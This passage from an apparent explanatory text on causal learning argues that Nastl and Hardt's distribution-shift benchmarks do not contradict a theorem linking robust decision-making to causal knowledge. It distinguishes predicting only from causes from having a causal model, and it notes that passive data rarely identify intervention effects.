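Nastl and Hardt's measurements don't conflict with the theorem, because each of their tasks tests only one shift, while the theorem requires near-optimal decisions under all shifts, including extreme ones. If one classifier is nearly optimal in both the old and the new environment, as under covariate shift, the theorem's second assumption fails for those environments, and a model can do well in them without causal knowledge.

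The theorem also assumes an agent that is told what has changed, whereas a benchmark model has to predict without that information. If an agent with a causal model of the running example were told how noisy the laboratory now is, it would use the reading fully when the instrument is good and ignore it when the instrument breaks. A predictor restricted to causes ignores the reading even when the instrument is good. Predicting only from causes is therefore different from having a causal model, and the 16 tasks tested only predictors restricted to causes.

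The theorem states what a successful agent must know but not how the agent can learn it. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that passive data almost never determine the effects of interventions, so the agent must have got that knowledge from experiments, varied environments or built-in assumptions.
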